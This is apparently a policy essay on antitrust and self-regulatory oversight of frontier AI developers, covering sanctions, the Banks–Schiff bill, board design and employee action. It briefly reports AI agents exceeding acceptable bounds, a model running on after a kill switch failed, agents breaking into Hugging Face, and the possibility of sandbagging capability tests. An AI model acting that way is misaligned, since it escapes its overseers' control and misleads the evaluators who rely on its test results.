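Graduated sanctions rely on a first offence doing limited damage. Suppose a body starts with a fine of 100 in the model's second or third case. The expected fine is 25 and the offender's own share of the harm is 40, so its expected loss is 65, against a gain of 300. A heavier fine for the next offence will not deter a company that expects one breach to put it far ahead. If that breach leads to a catastrophe, heavier fines for later offences may be of no use.

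Better monitoring would help more than a long series of escalating penalties. If the body caught every breach, a fine of 260 would be enough, instead of 1,040. But a fine of any size can only discourage a firm from releasing a dangerous model, so the body would also need a way to block the release.

Small penalties could still have a role, because many failures are not disastrous. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which AI agents went beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. On 20 September an automatic kill switch failed, and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that none of the recently disclosed incidents had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

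An overseer could apply rising penalties to the failures that come before a disaster, such as a late report, a skipped test or a shutdown system that nobody had checked. It would have to keep the first penalty low enough that companies still reported their mistakes. The villagers of Hirano were similarly lenient with neighbours who cut poles too early, but their leniency carried little risk because the poles would grow back.

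### When rivals agree to slow down

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing and bare limits on output, as unlawful without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a joint slowdown by AI companies as a limit on output, in which case a good safety argument would probably not make it lawful. The companies would face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each chose its own timetable.

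The 1978 Supreme Court case *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* shows how courts may treat an appeal to safety. The society's code of ethics stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap, careless work and put the public in danger. The Court rejected this defence, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that anyone who thought competition too dangerous in a particular industry should ask Congress for an exception.

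The engineers' argument closely resembles the claim that a race between AI developers makes them cut corners. But the society banned price competition on every job, simple or complex, while an AI agreement could apply only to models with a specific dangerous ability. The Court also accepted that professional rules can be lawful when they promote competition, and a common safety test might do so by helping customers compare products. A shared test is much easier to defend than a shared release date, but it does less to end the race.

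### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei made his request in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026. He wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support", and in a footnote he raised the possibility of antitrust waivers. He and his supporters have described the waiver he wants as narrow.

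Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), replied three days later that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". A moat is anything that protects a company from competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* shows that officials from both parties have doubts. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said existing laws already dealt with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division in the same years, said companies did not need to coordinate to make their products safe, and that the law already allowed genuine cooperation on safety.

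Kanter is right that each company can slow down alone, but his answer does not address the disadvantage of doing so while rivals carry on, which is the reason developers give for wanting to act together. However, a government rule binding them all would solve that problem without letting competitors negotiate the limits themselves.

OpenAI has focused more on what companies can already do. Its head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He cited the airline industry as a precedent for companies helping one another with safety, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. His remarks suggest that OpenAI thinks such cooperation needs no waiver, which is a weaker claim than that a joint slowdown would be lawful.

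Stanley Woodward, the current head of the antitrust division, said in the same week that he would meet any developer with concerns but that none had asked. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Koenig's word "broad" fits poorly with the narrow waiver Amodei described. An exemption for reporting a software weakness would be much narrower than one for delaying a whole generation of models.

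As an alternative, Woodward's department was considering updating 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks. That guidance reassured companies that they could share technical details of threats as long as they avoided subjects such as prices and output. Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. Either method could settle doubts about sharing test results or incident reports, but states and private companies could still sue, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

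Firms also lack general government guidance on collaborating with competitors, because the Biden administration withdrew the existing guidelines without replacing them. Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance* reports that the two agencies were taking public comments on new guidelines until April 2026.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would create a legal exemption for two kinds of cooperation between companies. Companies could share information and assistance about serious AI security risks, such as help with biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, or models that escape control. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI systems, provided they first told the Justice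 Department in writing about the risk and their plan.

The companies would not need the department's permission, but if sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any part of their action that served another purpose was insubstantial. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove this, or if the agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall.

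The bill states that its protection for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up a market. It contains no such statement about agreements to delay AI, although those are the agreements most likely to reduce competition. This gap may matter less than it appears, because the requirement to prove an exclusive safety purpose should catch many abuses. Secrecy is a bigger concern, because the government would have to withhold the companies' notices from the public, so customers and smaller rivals might not learn that the companies had agreed to a slowdown, let alone why.

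An earlier House version, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have given enforcers more power by requiring companies to notify the FTC as well and ending their protection if either agency determined that they were behaving unreasonably. This would have protected the public better but given companies less certainty.

Google endorsed the Senate bill in a release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026), saying it would give the industry clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and working on standards. But the bill would not create an oversight body. It would let developers agree to slow down without assigning anyone to check that they had, and it sets no penalty for a company that breaks the agreement. It is also unclear whether the bill's protection would cover members who jointly punished another member.

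The bill has made little visible progress. Banks and Schiff introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105*. PolicyRisk's *S5105* listed no votes on it at the end of August, and there is no public sign of a vote since. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In early December it was unclear whether the final version of the defence bill would include an exemption.

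The exemption has little time to pass, because unpassed bills expire when a new Congress begins in January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, and that the November argument over the defence bill centred on chip exports to China.

### Would joint safety rules shut out smaller developers?

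Ferguson's objection is partly about who would gain. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies also asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Max von Thun, European director of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware that many in the industry are sincere about safety, but he still objects to letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

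OpenAI and Anthropic have a clear commercial motive, since they spend huge sums on their models while open-weight rivals offer cheaper ones only a few months behind. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of the calls for a slowdown suspicious. She thinks the companies have both safety concerns and commercial worries. Since both motives can lead to the same proposal, it makes more sense to judge the rules by how they would affect competitors.

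Supporters can point out that the main proposals would place no new duties on a typical start-up. Anthropic's framework for a federal law, as Baker Botts describe it, would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). However, a private body's standards could affect start-ups too if customers or insurers began to demand its certificate from everyone.

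Open-weight developers have a different worry, because a rule can exclude them while placing little burden on anyone else. In September California's governor ordered work towards a kill switch for rogue frontier models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can turn it off, but a developer that has published the weights cannot recall the copies. A strict kill-switch rule could therefore effectively ban open-weight frontier models.

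Such a rule might still be justified. People already alter open-weight models to stop them refusing dangerous requests, and then share the results. Some supporters say this helps security researchers, but Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that she thinks the harm outweighs the benefit. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that controls that depend on a company's platform become less effective when people run a model on their own hardware, and that further training can remove safeguards built into the model. But keeping a model closed does not make it safe, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though no one had published their weights.

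Exempting small developers also becomes harder to defend as their models improve. Ansari notes that an ability which takes 10²⁶ training calculations in one model might take only 10²⁴, a hundredth as many, in a model that does more computing each time it answers. A training limit set at 10²⁶ would miss the second model, while a much lower limit would cover many smaller companies. Rules based on what a model can do would treat large and small developers alike, but small ones would find the cost of testing harder to bear.

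The wording of a rule can help distinguish safety measures from companies' attempts to protect themselves. If a rule says that a model must not help a novice build a biological weapon, every developer is free to find a way to comply. But requiring a model to run only on its developer's own computers prescribes a method that the largest American companies already use. There may be good reasons for that requirement, but those companies should not be the only ones to decide whether they are good enough.

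## How could a body run by the developers be designed?

Anyone designing an oversight body for frontier developers has to decide which companies must join, who sits on its board, who funds it, and which part of the government can overrule it. Several proposals from 2026 answer at least some of these questions. Most borrow from FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, and none has become law.

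### The proposals of 2026

Thomas's first plan, published in April, would have Congress create a new agency and require large developers to join a self-regulatory organisation, with the existing Frontier Model Forum serving as that organisation. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a similar body, a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO), which the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. On 14 July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body that could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if necessary.

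Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* (Eastland and Cook) relied on unnamed sources, one of whom said that President Trump had not yet reviewed the plan. Unusually, the plan would let Wall Street firms, which fear AI-assisted cyberattacks, help the technology companies set the standards. That would give some potential victims of a developer's mistake a say in the rules. Claims Journal (2026) noted that the funding, the tests and the SEC's exact role were all unclear.

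In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, published on 30 July, Thomas (2026) replaced several features of his April plan. He now wanted to build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models, instead of creating a new agency.

Dario Amodei prefers a government regulator. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models with aircraft and uses the Federal Aviation Administration as his example. Developers would have no seats on the regulator, and either the agency or private organisations it authorised would do the testing. Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework alongside the essay.

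| Proposal | Who must take part | Board | Money | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | Developers above set levels of computing power, revenue or research spending | One seat for each member, plus independent directors | Members' fees | A new agency has the final say |
| Thomas, July | Developers of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Elected industry governors and a larger number of independents | A levy on suppliers of computing power | An agency built from CAISI approves the rules |
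| Hassabis | Developers whose models reach set benchmark scores, voluntarily at first | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Mostly from industry | Federal oversight by an unnamed agency |
| Google | Developers of a frontier model, with 10²⁶ operations as a possible starting point | Independent directors and industry representatives | From industry | Oversight by Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency |
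| Bessent, as reported | Not known | Not known | Unclear | The body reports to the SEC |
| Amodei and Anthropic | Developers above 10²⁵ operations that also pass a revenue or spending test | None | Possibly public or pooled money for outside evaluators | An agency can act against unsafe models, perhaps only through the courts |

### Who must join?

The simplest test of whether the rules apply to a model is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Thomas would start at 10²⁶, a level that only a handful of models had reached by July. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, so it knows in advance whether the rules will apply. But the number doesn't measure how dangerous the model is.

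Anthropic's framework sets a lower limit, 10²⁵ operations, but adds a company-size test of $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

Thomas's rule would cover a start-up that uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations, earns $100 million and spends $700 million on research, but Anthropic's wouldn't. The reverse is true of a large company that uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations and earns $2 billion from AI. The proposals differ partly because member companies vote under Thomas's but not under Anthropic's. Thomas therefore wants start-ups to join and defend their interests, whereas being covered by Anthropic's framework would only add to a start-up's costs.

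Hassabis would define a frontier model by its scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. Google also wants to replace the count of operations with a test of capability. Such a test comes closest to measuring the danger, but a developer cannot be sure whether the rules cover a model until the model exists. A developer might also train a model to score badly to avoid the rules. Hassabis expects the label "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, which may attract companies while testing is voluntary, but the label will be less attractive once it can delay a release.

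The choice of benchmarks also determines which dangers a rule covers. Google's test would measure whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's list of risks also includes loss of control and the automation of AI research, so a model that was dangerous mainly for those reasons could fall outside Google's rule. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* makes the broader complaint that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem as well as recommending rules.

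Whoever can change the threshold decides who bears the costs and who gets a vote. Established developers might lower it to burden smaller rivals, or choose a test that narrowly excludes their own models. Hassabis would nevertheless let the standards body set the benchmarks, and Google would accept either a government institute or the FARO. Thomas would have the supervising agency decide, and the agency could also designate a company that had clearly organized its business to avoid the rules. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year. Letting the government set the threshold is safer, although an agency may be slow to notice that the threshold is out of date.

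In Hassabis's voluntary first stage, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. Testing would become compulsory only once it had proved reliable. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told TechCentral that with voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". A trial period is still useful because a compulsory test that wrongly fails safe models would do real damage, but there is a risk that testing never becomes compulsory.

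### Board seats and elections

In April, Thomas proposed giving every member a seat, so that no developer would have to trust a rival to represent it. But the board would become unwieldy as membership grew. With a dozen members, it would need 26 seats for independents to outnumber industry by two. Thomas now prefers elected industry governors, with a seat for each founding developer only during a transition. A governor who needs votes from several companies has less reason to push for a rule that suits just one.

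Thomas does not specify a voting method, but the choice would matter in such a small group. Suppose twelve firms elect six governors. If each firm can give one vote to each of six candidates, any seven firms that agree can fill every seat. If a firm can instead give all six of its votes to one candidate, any two firms that agree can be sure of electing someone. This method, called cumulative voting, protects smaller developers better, but it also makes it easier for two firms to put their own advocate on the board. Weighting votes by revenue might please the largest developers, but it would give them control of the industry seats.

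Independent governors limit the damage that any of these methods could do. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and Thomas wants independents to outnumber industry governors by two or three. He also sees independents as a defence against voting blocs of companies that own parts of one another. Google and Amazon, for example, have both invested in Anthropic, so governors from different companies may share a financial interest.

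TechCentral described Hassabis's board as having an independent majority, but neither his essay nor Google's paper gives numbers. Hassabis wants leading technical experts on the board. Thomas thinks members don't need to be leading experts, because the staff would draft the rules and the board would only approve them. He would look for judgement and experience of challenging companies, which are closer to the skills of an activist investor.

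Board members who are independent when appointed may not stay independent. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report concerns about "composition drift" at FINRA, in which public governors' changing conflicts of interest pull the board away from public priorities. A fixed number of public seats cannot prevent this by itself.

### How a board of thirteen would vote

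A board could have seven independent and six industry governors. If everyone attends, an ordinary motion needs seven votes, so the independents can pass it alone. They could require a safety test that every developer opposed. The industry governors would need one independent's vote to pass a motion.

An independent majority of one is fragile. If one independent is absent, the vote can tie at six each, and if two are absent, industry has a majority of those present. A single independent who regularly sided with the companies would give them control. With nine independents, one could change sides and the others would still win by eight votes to seven, so Thomas's preferred margin of two or three is a sensible precaution.

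Thomas proposes a stricter rule for choosing independent governors. A nominating committee with an independent majority would put forward a candidate, who would need support from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. A majority of six is four, so any three of the six industry governors could block a candidate. So could any three of the six independents who remain while one of their seven seats is empty.

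This rule makes it harder for the companies to capture the board outright, because they cannot install a friendly governor without the support of four independents. But they could still influence the board gradually. Three companies with one governor each could reject every candidate known for toughness, so as terms expired, the independent seats would pass to people most industry governors found acceptable.

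Deadlock over an independent seat would increase that influence. While the seat was empty, each side would have six governors, and the independents could no longer pass a motion alone. If a second independent's term ended, industry would lead by six to five. The companies could win control of ordinary votes by refusing to fill vacancies, which would put more pressure on the independents to compromise on a candidate. Thomas lets the supervising agency veto a new governor, but he gives nobody the power to fill a seat when the two groups disagree.

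The board could require seven votes for every motion, even when seats are empty. This would prevent the six industry governors from acting alone, but if one of the seven independent seats were vacant, the remaining independents could not act alone either. Alternatively, governors could stay in office until their successors arrive. This would preserve the independent majority, but four of the seven independents could keep a colleague in office indefinitely by rejecting every replacement.

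A deadline would probably work better. If the two groups had not agreed within, say, 90 days, the nominating committee could fill the seat itself. Industry could then delay an appointment but not prevent it. But some governors would take office without the industry-wide respect that Thomas's double vote is meant to secure.

### Money and staff

Good AI engineers are expensive. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for one engineer's pay, so a body with 200 of them would spend $200 million a year on pay alone. Testing also needs a lot of computing power, which is partly why Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry.

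Members' fees are the simplest source of funding but the most open to pressure. If five developers split the $200 million equally, the body would lose a fifth of it if one resigned or refused to pay. Nguyen and colleagues compare developers who fund their own evaluators to companies that pay credit-rating agencies to rate them, an arrangement that undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis.

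Thomas's July plan replaces fees with a levy on suppliers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers. A levy of 0.1% on $200 billion of spending would raise the same $200 million, and no developer could cut off the money by resigning. Foreign and open-weight models running on American computers would also contribute. Congress would set a minimum and a maximum rate so that nobody could underfund the body or let it grow unchecked. The levy has two drawbacks. Customers with no connection to frontier AI might have to pay it, and some large suppliers of computing power, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, are also AI developers.

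Nguyen and colleagues would split the funding by purpose. Only neutral money from outside the industry would pay for defining what counts as safe, while developers would pay for shared testing tools. Organisations with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. Each developer's funding would come with several years of access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it could not quietly withdraw the funding or the access. This split would protect the standards better than a levy, provided a government or foundation was willing to pay for them.

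Staff will need more than high pay to be independent. Thomas wants full-time employees who answer to the board, and would separate those who enforce the rules from those who design the tests. Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who would form a committee across the companies and could warn the board directly about new risks. These officers might need a licence from the body to sign off on a test. Because they could take that licence to another employer, they might find it easier to refuse a manager who wanted a quick approval.

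Nguyen and colleagues also want rules on conflicts of interest, so that evaluation becomes a career rather than a route to a job at a developer. They warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Its staff would need security clearances and a system for handling secret findings. They propose setting up that system before the first such finding, with public ratings, confidential reports for developers, and classified details of dangerous abilities.

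### Which agency should supervise the body?

The SEC has the most experience of supervising self-regulatory bodies, but it lacks the technical knowledge and arrangements for secret work needed to assess whether an AI model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. As Thomas points out, Congress has also used such bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing, which other agencies supervise, although Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) described the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them.

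Thomas settles on CAISI because it already has the core expertise, after finding fault with every alternative. A new agency could take years to set up, committees drawn from several agencies have been cumbersome, and the Commerce Department tends to favour industry. He would keep CAISI's testing work in the Commerce Department but separate it from the standards institute that houses it now.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also proposes building on CAISI, but would give it less power. The most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. Developers would make the final decision, and they could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline.

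The supervisor has to push the body to keep writing rules as well as restrain it, because members may prefer to write one set that satisfies the law and then stop. Thomas would let the agency request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. Developers would then have a reason to act first, since they would rather draft the rule themselves.

Politicians could influence the body through the agency that supervises it. According to Thomas, the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, following the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Choosing a different agency wouldn't keep politics out of the supervision, so Thomas relies on the body's own board for independence. Its governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

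Long terms would protect governors from dismissal, but the agency would still approve the body's rules and budget. A hostile administration could refuse to approve a stronger test even if the board fully supported it. Thomas would limit such interference by confining the agency's edits to listed subjects, requiring it to take public comment on its requests and give reasons for its rules, and letting courts settle disputes.

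TechCentral notes that Hassabis's body would also leave the government its export-control powers, which officials used against Anthropic's Fable 5. A developer could therefore pass every test and still have to withdraw its model.

### Why the government must approve the rules

American constitutional law also requires a strong supervisor. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot let a private body make binding law on its own. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. The Court objected especially to giving some companies this power over their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it accepted a system in which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission made the decision.

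The doctrine applies when the law forces companies to obey, as it would under Thomas's plans. It does not stop a voluntary association from binding its members by contract.

The main recent test comes from horse racing. In 2020 Congress put a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping and track safety. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the law unconstitutional in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had too little control over the rules. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to change them. In 2024 the same court accepted the new rulemaking system but struck down the Authority's enforcement powers, because the FTC could review a penalty only after the Authority had investigated and punished someone. Two other appeals courts rejected similar challenges.

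In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth Circuit's 2024 decision and told the lower court to reconsider the case in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. There, the Court had just allowed a private company to help a federal agency calculate charges on telephone companies, because the agency kept the power to decide. That reasoning favours self-regulatory bodies whose supervisors control the rules, but it does not settle how much a body may do alone when it punishes a member.

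FINRA has faced a similar challenge. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expulsion would probably have put the firm out of business before any review could help it. The court did not find FINRA as a whole unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025.

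In July 2026, Thomas wrote that some courts had suggested a supervisor must be able to edit a private body's rules, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, submitted a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, another case related to FINRA.

The safest design for an AI body would have the agency approve every rule before it took effect and review any severe penalty before it applied, but both steps take time. In April Thomas wanted minor changes, such as an updated benchmark, to take effect immediately, as part of his case that a self-regulatory body could keep up with AI. His July plan, however, requires the agency to approve all new rules. Delaying penalties could be more dangerous than delaying rules, because a harmful model might stay in use while the agency considered its suspension. The agency would need its own emergency power to suspend the model before finishing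 its review.

Too much government control creates a different legal problem. If courts treated the body as part of the government, the president might be entitled to more control over its governors. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the two layers of protection from dismissal for members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an auditing regulator that Google lists among its models for an oversight body. Thomas's governors could be removed only by their own board, so they might face a similar challenge. The government therefore needs enough control to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, but each increase in control makes it harder to argue that the body is private.

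### Foreign and open-weight models

Hassabis suggests that his framework could apply to every frontier model from any country, with open or closed weights. He does not explain how an American body would make a Chinese developer take part. Thomas would bar American cloud providers and resellers from offering a closed foreign model until the body had certified the version they planned to sell. Determined individuals could still get access to the model, but Thomas thinks business customers account for most of the use and much of the risk.

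Foreign developers would have to follow rules they could not vote on. Thomas argues that foreigners cannot get the security clearances that some tests require, and that foreign companies already list their shares in New York under rules they did not write. But his plan would let American developers draft the conditions for their foreign competitors to enter the market, so the supervising agency would have to check those rules especially carefully.

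Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, because they doubt that other countries would trust an American body funded by industry. Google and Thomas both favour reciprocal agreements, in which countries would recognise one another's approvals. These agreements offer little to countries that use frontier AI but do not build it. As TechCentral complains, Hassabis's plan gives no African government a say in which models reach its market.

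Developers of open-weight models have little reason to seek approval, since anyone can already download their work. Thomas would therefore make the American company that deploys such a model responsible for it. The supervising agency could keep a register of models that had passed publicly funded tests, and companies could deploy only those models. Companies would also have to declare, under penalty, that they had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards. These rules would still not reach someone who ran a copy in secret.

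Companies deploying open-weight models would answer to the agency and have no part in the self-regulatory body. That would stop the closed developers from deciding whether their cheapest competitors were safe enough. Hassabis would instead put open-source representatives on the board, where they could argue against a rule that disadvantaged them but might be outvoted.

### Do the developers need a vote?

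*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that developers' expertise should inform the rules but that government must have the final authority to set and enforce them. ARI says each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. A supervised body would satisfy part of ARI's demand, because an agency would approve the rules. But whoever writes the first draft has a large influence on the result, especially when the agency lacks the knowledge to write a better one.

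Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator the same advantages as a self-regulatory body, including industry funding, high salaries, quicker procedures and committees of industry experts. But he says Congress has never given an ordinary regulator all of these, while it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory bodies. This argument is about what Congress will pass. It does not show that developers would write better rules or that they need votes on the board, since they could lend staff to technical committees and pay a levy without having votes.

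Developers may support an oversight body only if they get votes in it. Thomas presented his April plan partly as a bargain, in which developers help to write the rules and safety advocates get binding rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed, while more modest ones that followed industry practice had become law. A compromise therefore looks more achievable than a regulator that the whole industry opposes. However, Anthropic has asked for a government agency, so the industry is not united in wanting to write its own rules.

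Both approaches have opponents who want less regulation. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for bureaucracy. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) defended a private body because AI moves faster than federal rulemaking, but noted that an article in the same publication had called for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies a year earlier. That article argued that they were opaque and unaccountable, and exercised powers that belonged in government.

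Thomas also suggests a way to start before Congress acts. The president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organise private industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and exempt it from competition law. The developers would write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI, and federal agencies could refuse to buy from companies that did not follow the approved guidelines. This would give the developers' rules a government check that the planned Standards Authority lacks. But a company that did not need federal contracts could still stay out of the agreement.

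## Could employees, users or the wider public be the members instead?

A body run by developers has a conflict of interest, since its members could profit from weak rules while other people bore most of the harm. The members could instead be the developers' employees, their users or the general public. Any of these groups would need to know what happens inside a company, have something to withhold from a company that ignored them, and speak for the people at risk. Employees know the most, but they are few and well paid. The public has the best claim to speak for those at risk, but it knows little about unreleased models and has little that a developer needs.

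### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that research. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that they had not yet asked any company to slow down.

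In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on the first day. It had 1,134 entries, almost a quarter of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, and the other 18 came from elsewhere. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as well as a recruiter and an account executive. The total later reached 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison.

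Even so, most employees did not sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a rough estimate by Andrew Trask, who compared the early signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and put the share who signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. Those who had not signed within a day may have been busy, afraid or opposed, so the figures are a poor measure of what the other staff thought, and a body claiming to represent AI workers would need a better one.

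The letter was also less independent of the employers than it looked. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* (2026). The letter is therefore good evidence that some staff and managers agreed on a request to the government, but much weaker evidence about whether staff would resist a decision their own employer wanted to make.

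thezvi argues that careful wording made the broad support possible. The organisers separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, and they did not spell out the worst dangers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the result badly understated the risk.

The signatories also disagreed with one another. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI's Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

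An oversight body has to settle such disagreements, which a letter can leave open. *Pacing the Frontier* gave employees a collective voice, but it has no elected leaders, no procedure for deciding what to ask for next, and no rules that bind its signatories.

It was still a large step from 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public letter, six of them anonymously. They argued that, without effective government oversight of the companies, staff were "among the few people who can hold them accountable", according to The Hill. They also complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Some staff still face such limits. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) describes a British DeepMind contract that banned criticism of the company for life, though Google says it does not enforce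 such terms against former staff.

### Strikes, unions and resignations

Employees have power over developers, who depend heavily on their work. OpenAI's employees used that power in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 threatened to move to Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within a week. Three of the four directors who had removed him then lost their seats.

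The OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman belonged to a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity, not to investors. So in the clearest display of staff power at a frontier developer, employees defeated an overseer. They may have been right about the dismissal, which the board never explained well. But the episode shows that employees with leverage will not necessarily use it to restrain their company.

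Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that employees should use their leverage to press for safety. Top researchers are so scarce that a dozen of them could force a company to negotiate by threatening to leave. They would not need a formal union, because American labour law protects two or more workers who act together over their working conditions. Many safety questions are also workplace questions, such as how many people a safety team employs or whether AI will replace the researchers themselves.

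Unions might also avoid part of the competition-law problem, since agreements between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies. Suppose OpenAI told its researchers to build a kind of model that is harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic would otherwise build it first. The researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike rather than build it. If both groups agreed to refuse, neither company would gain an advantage.

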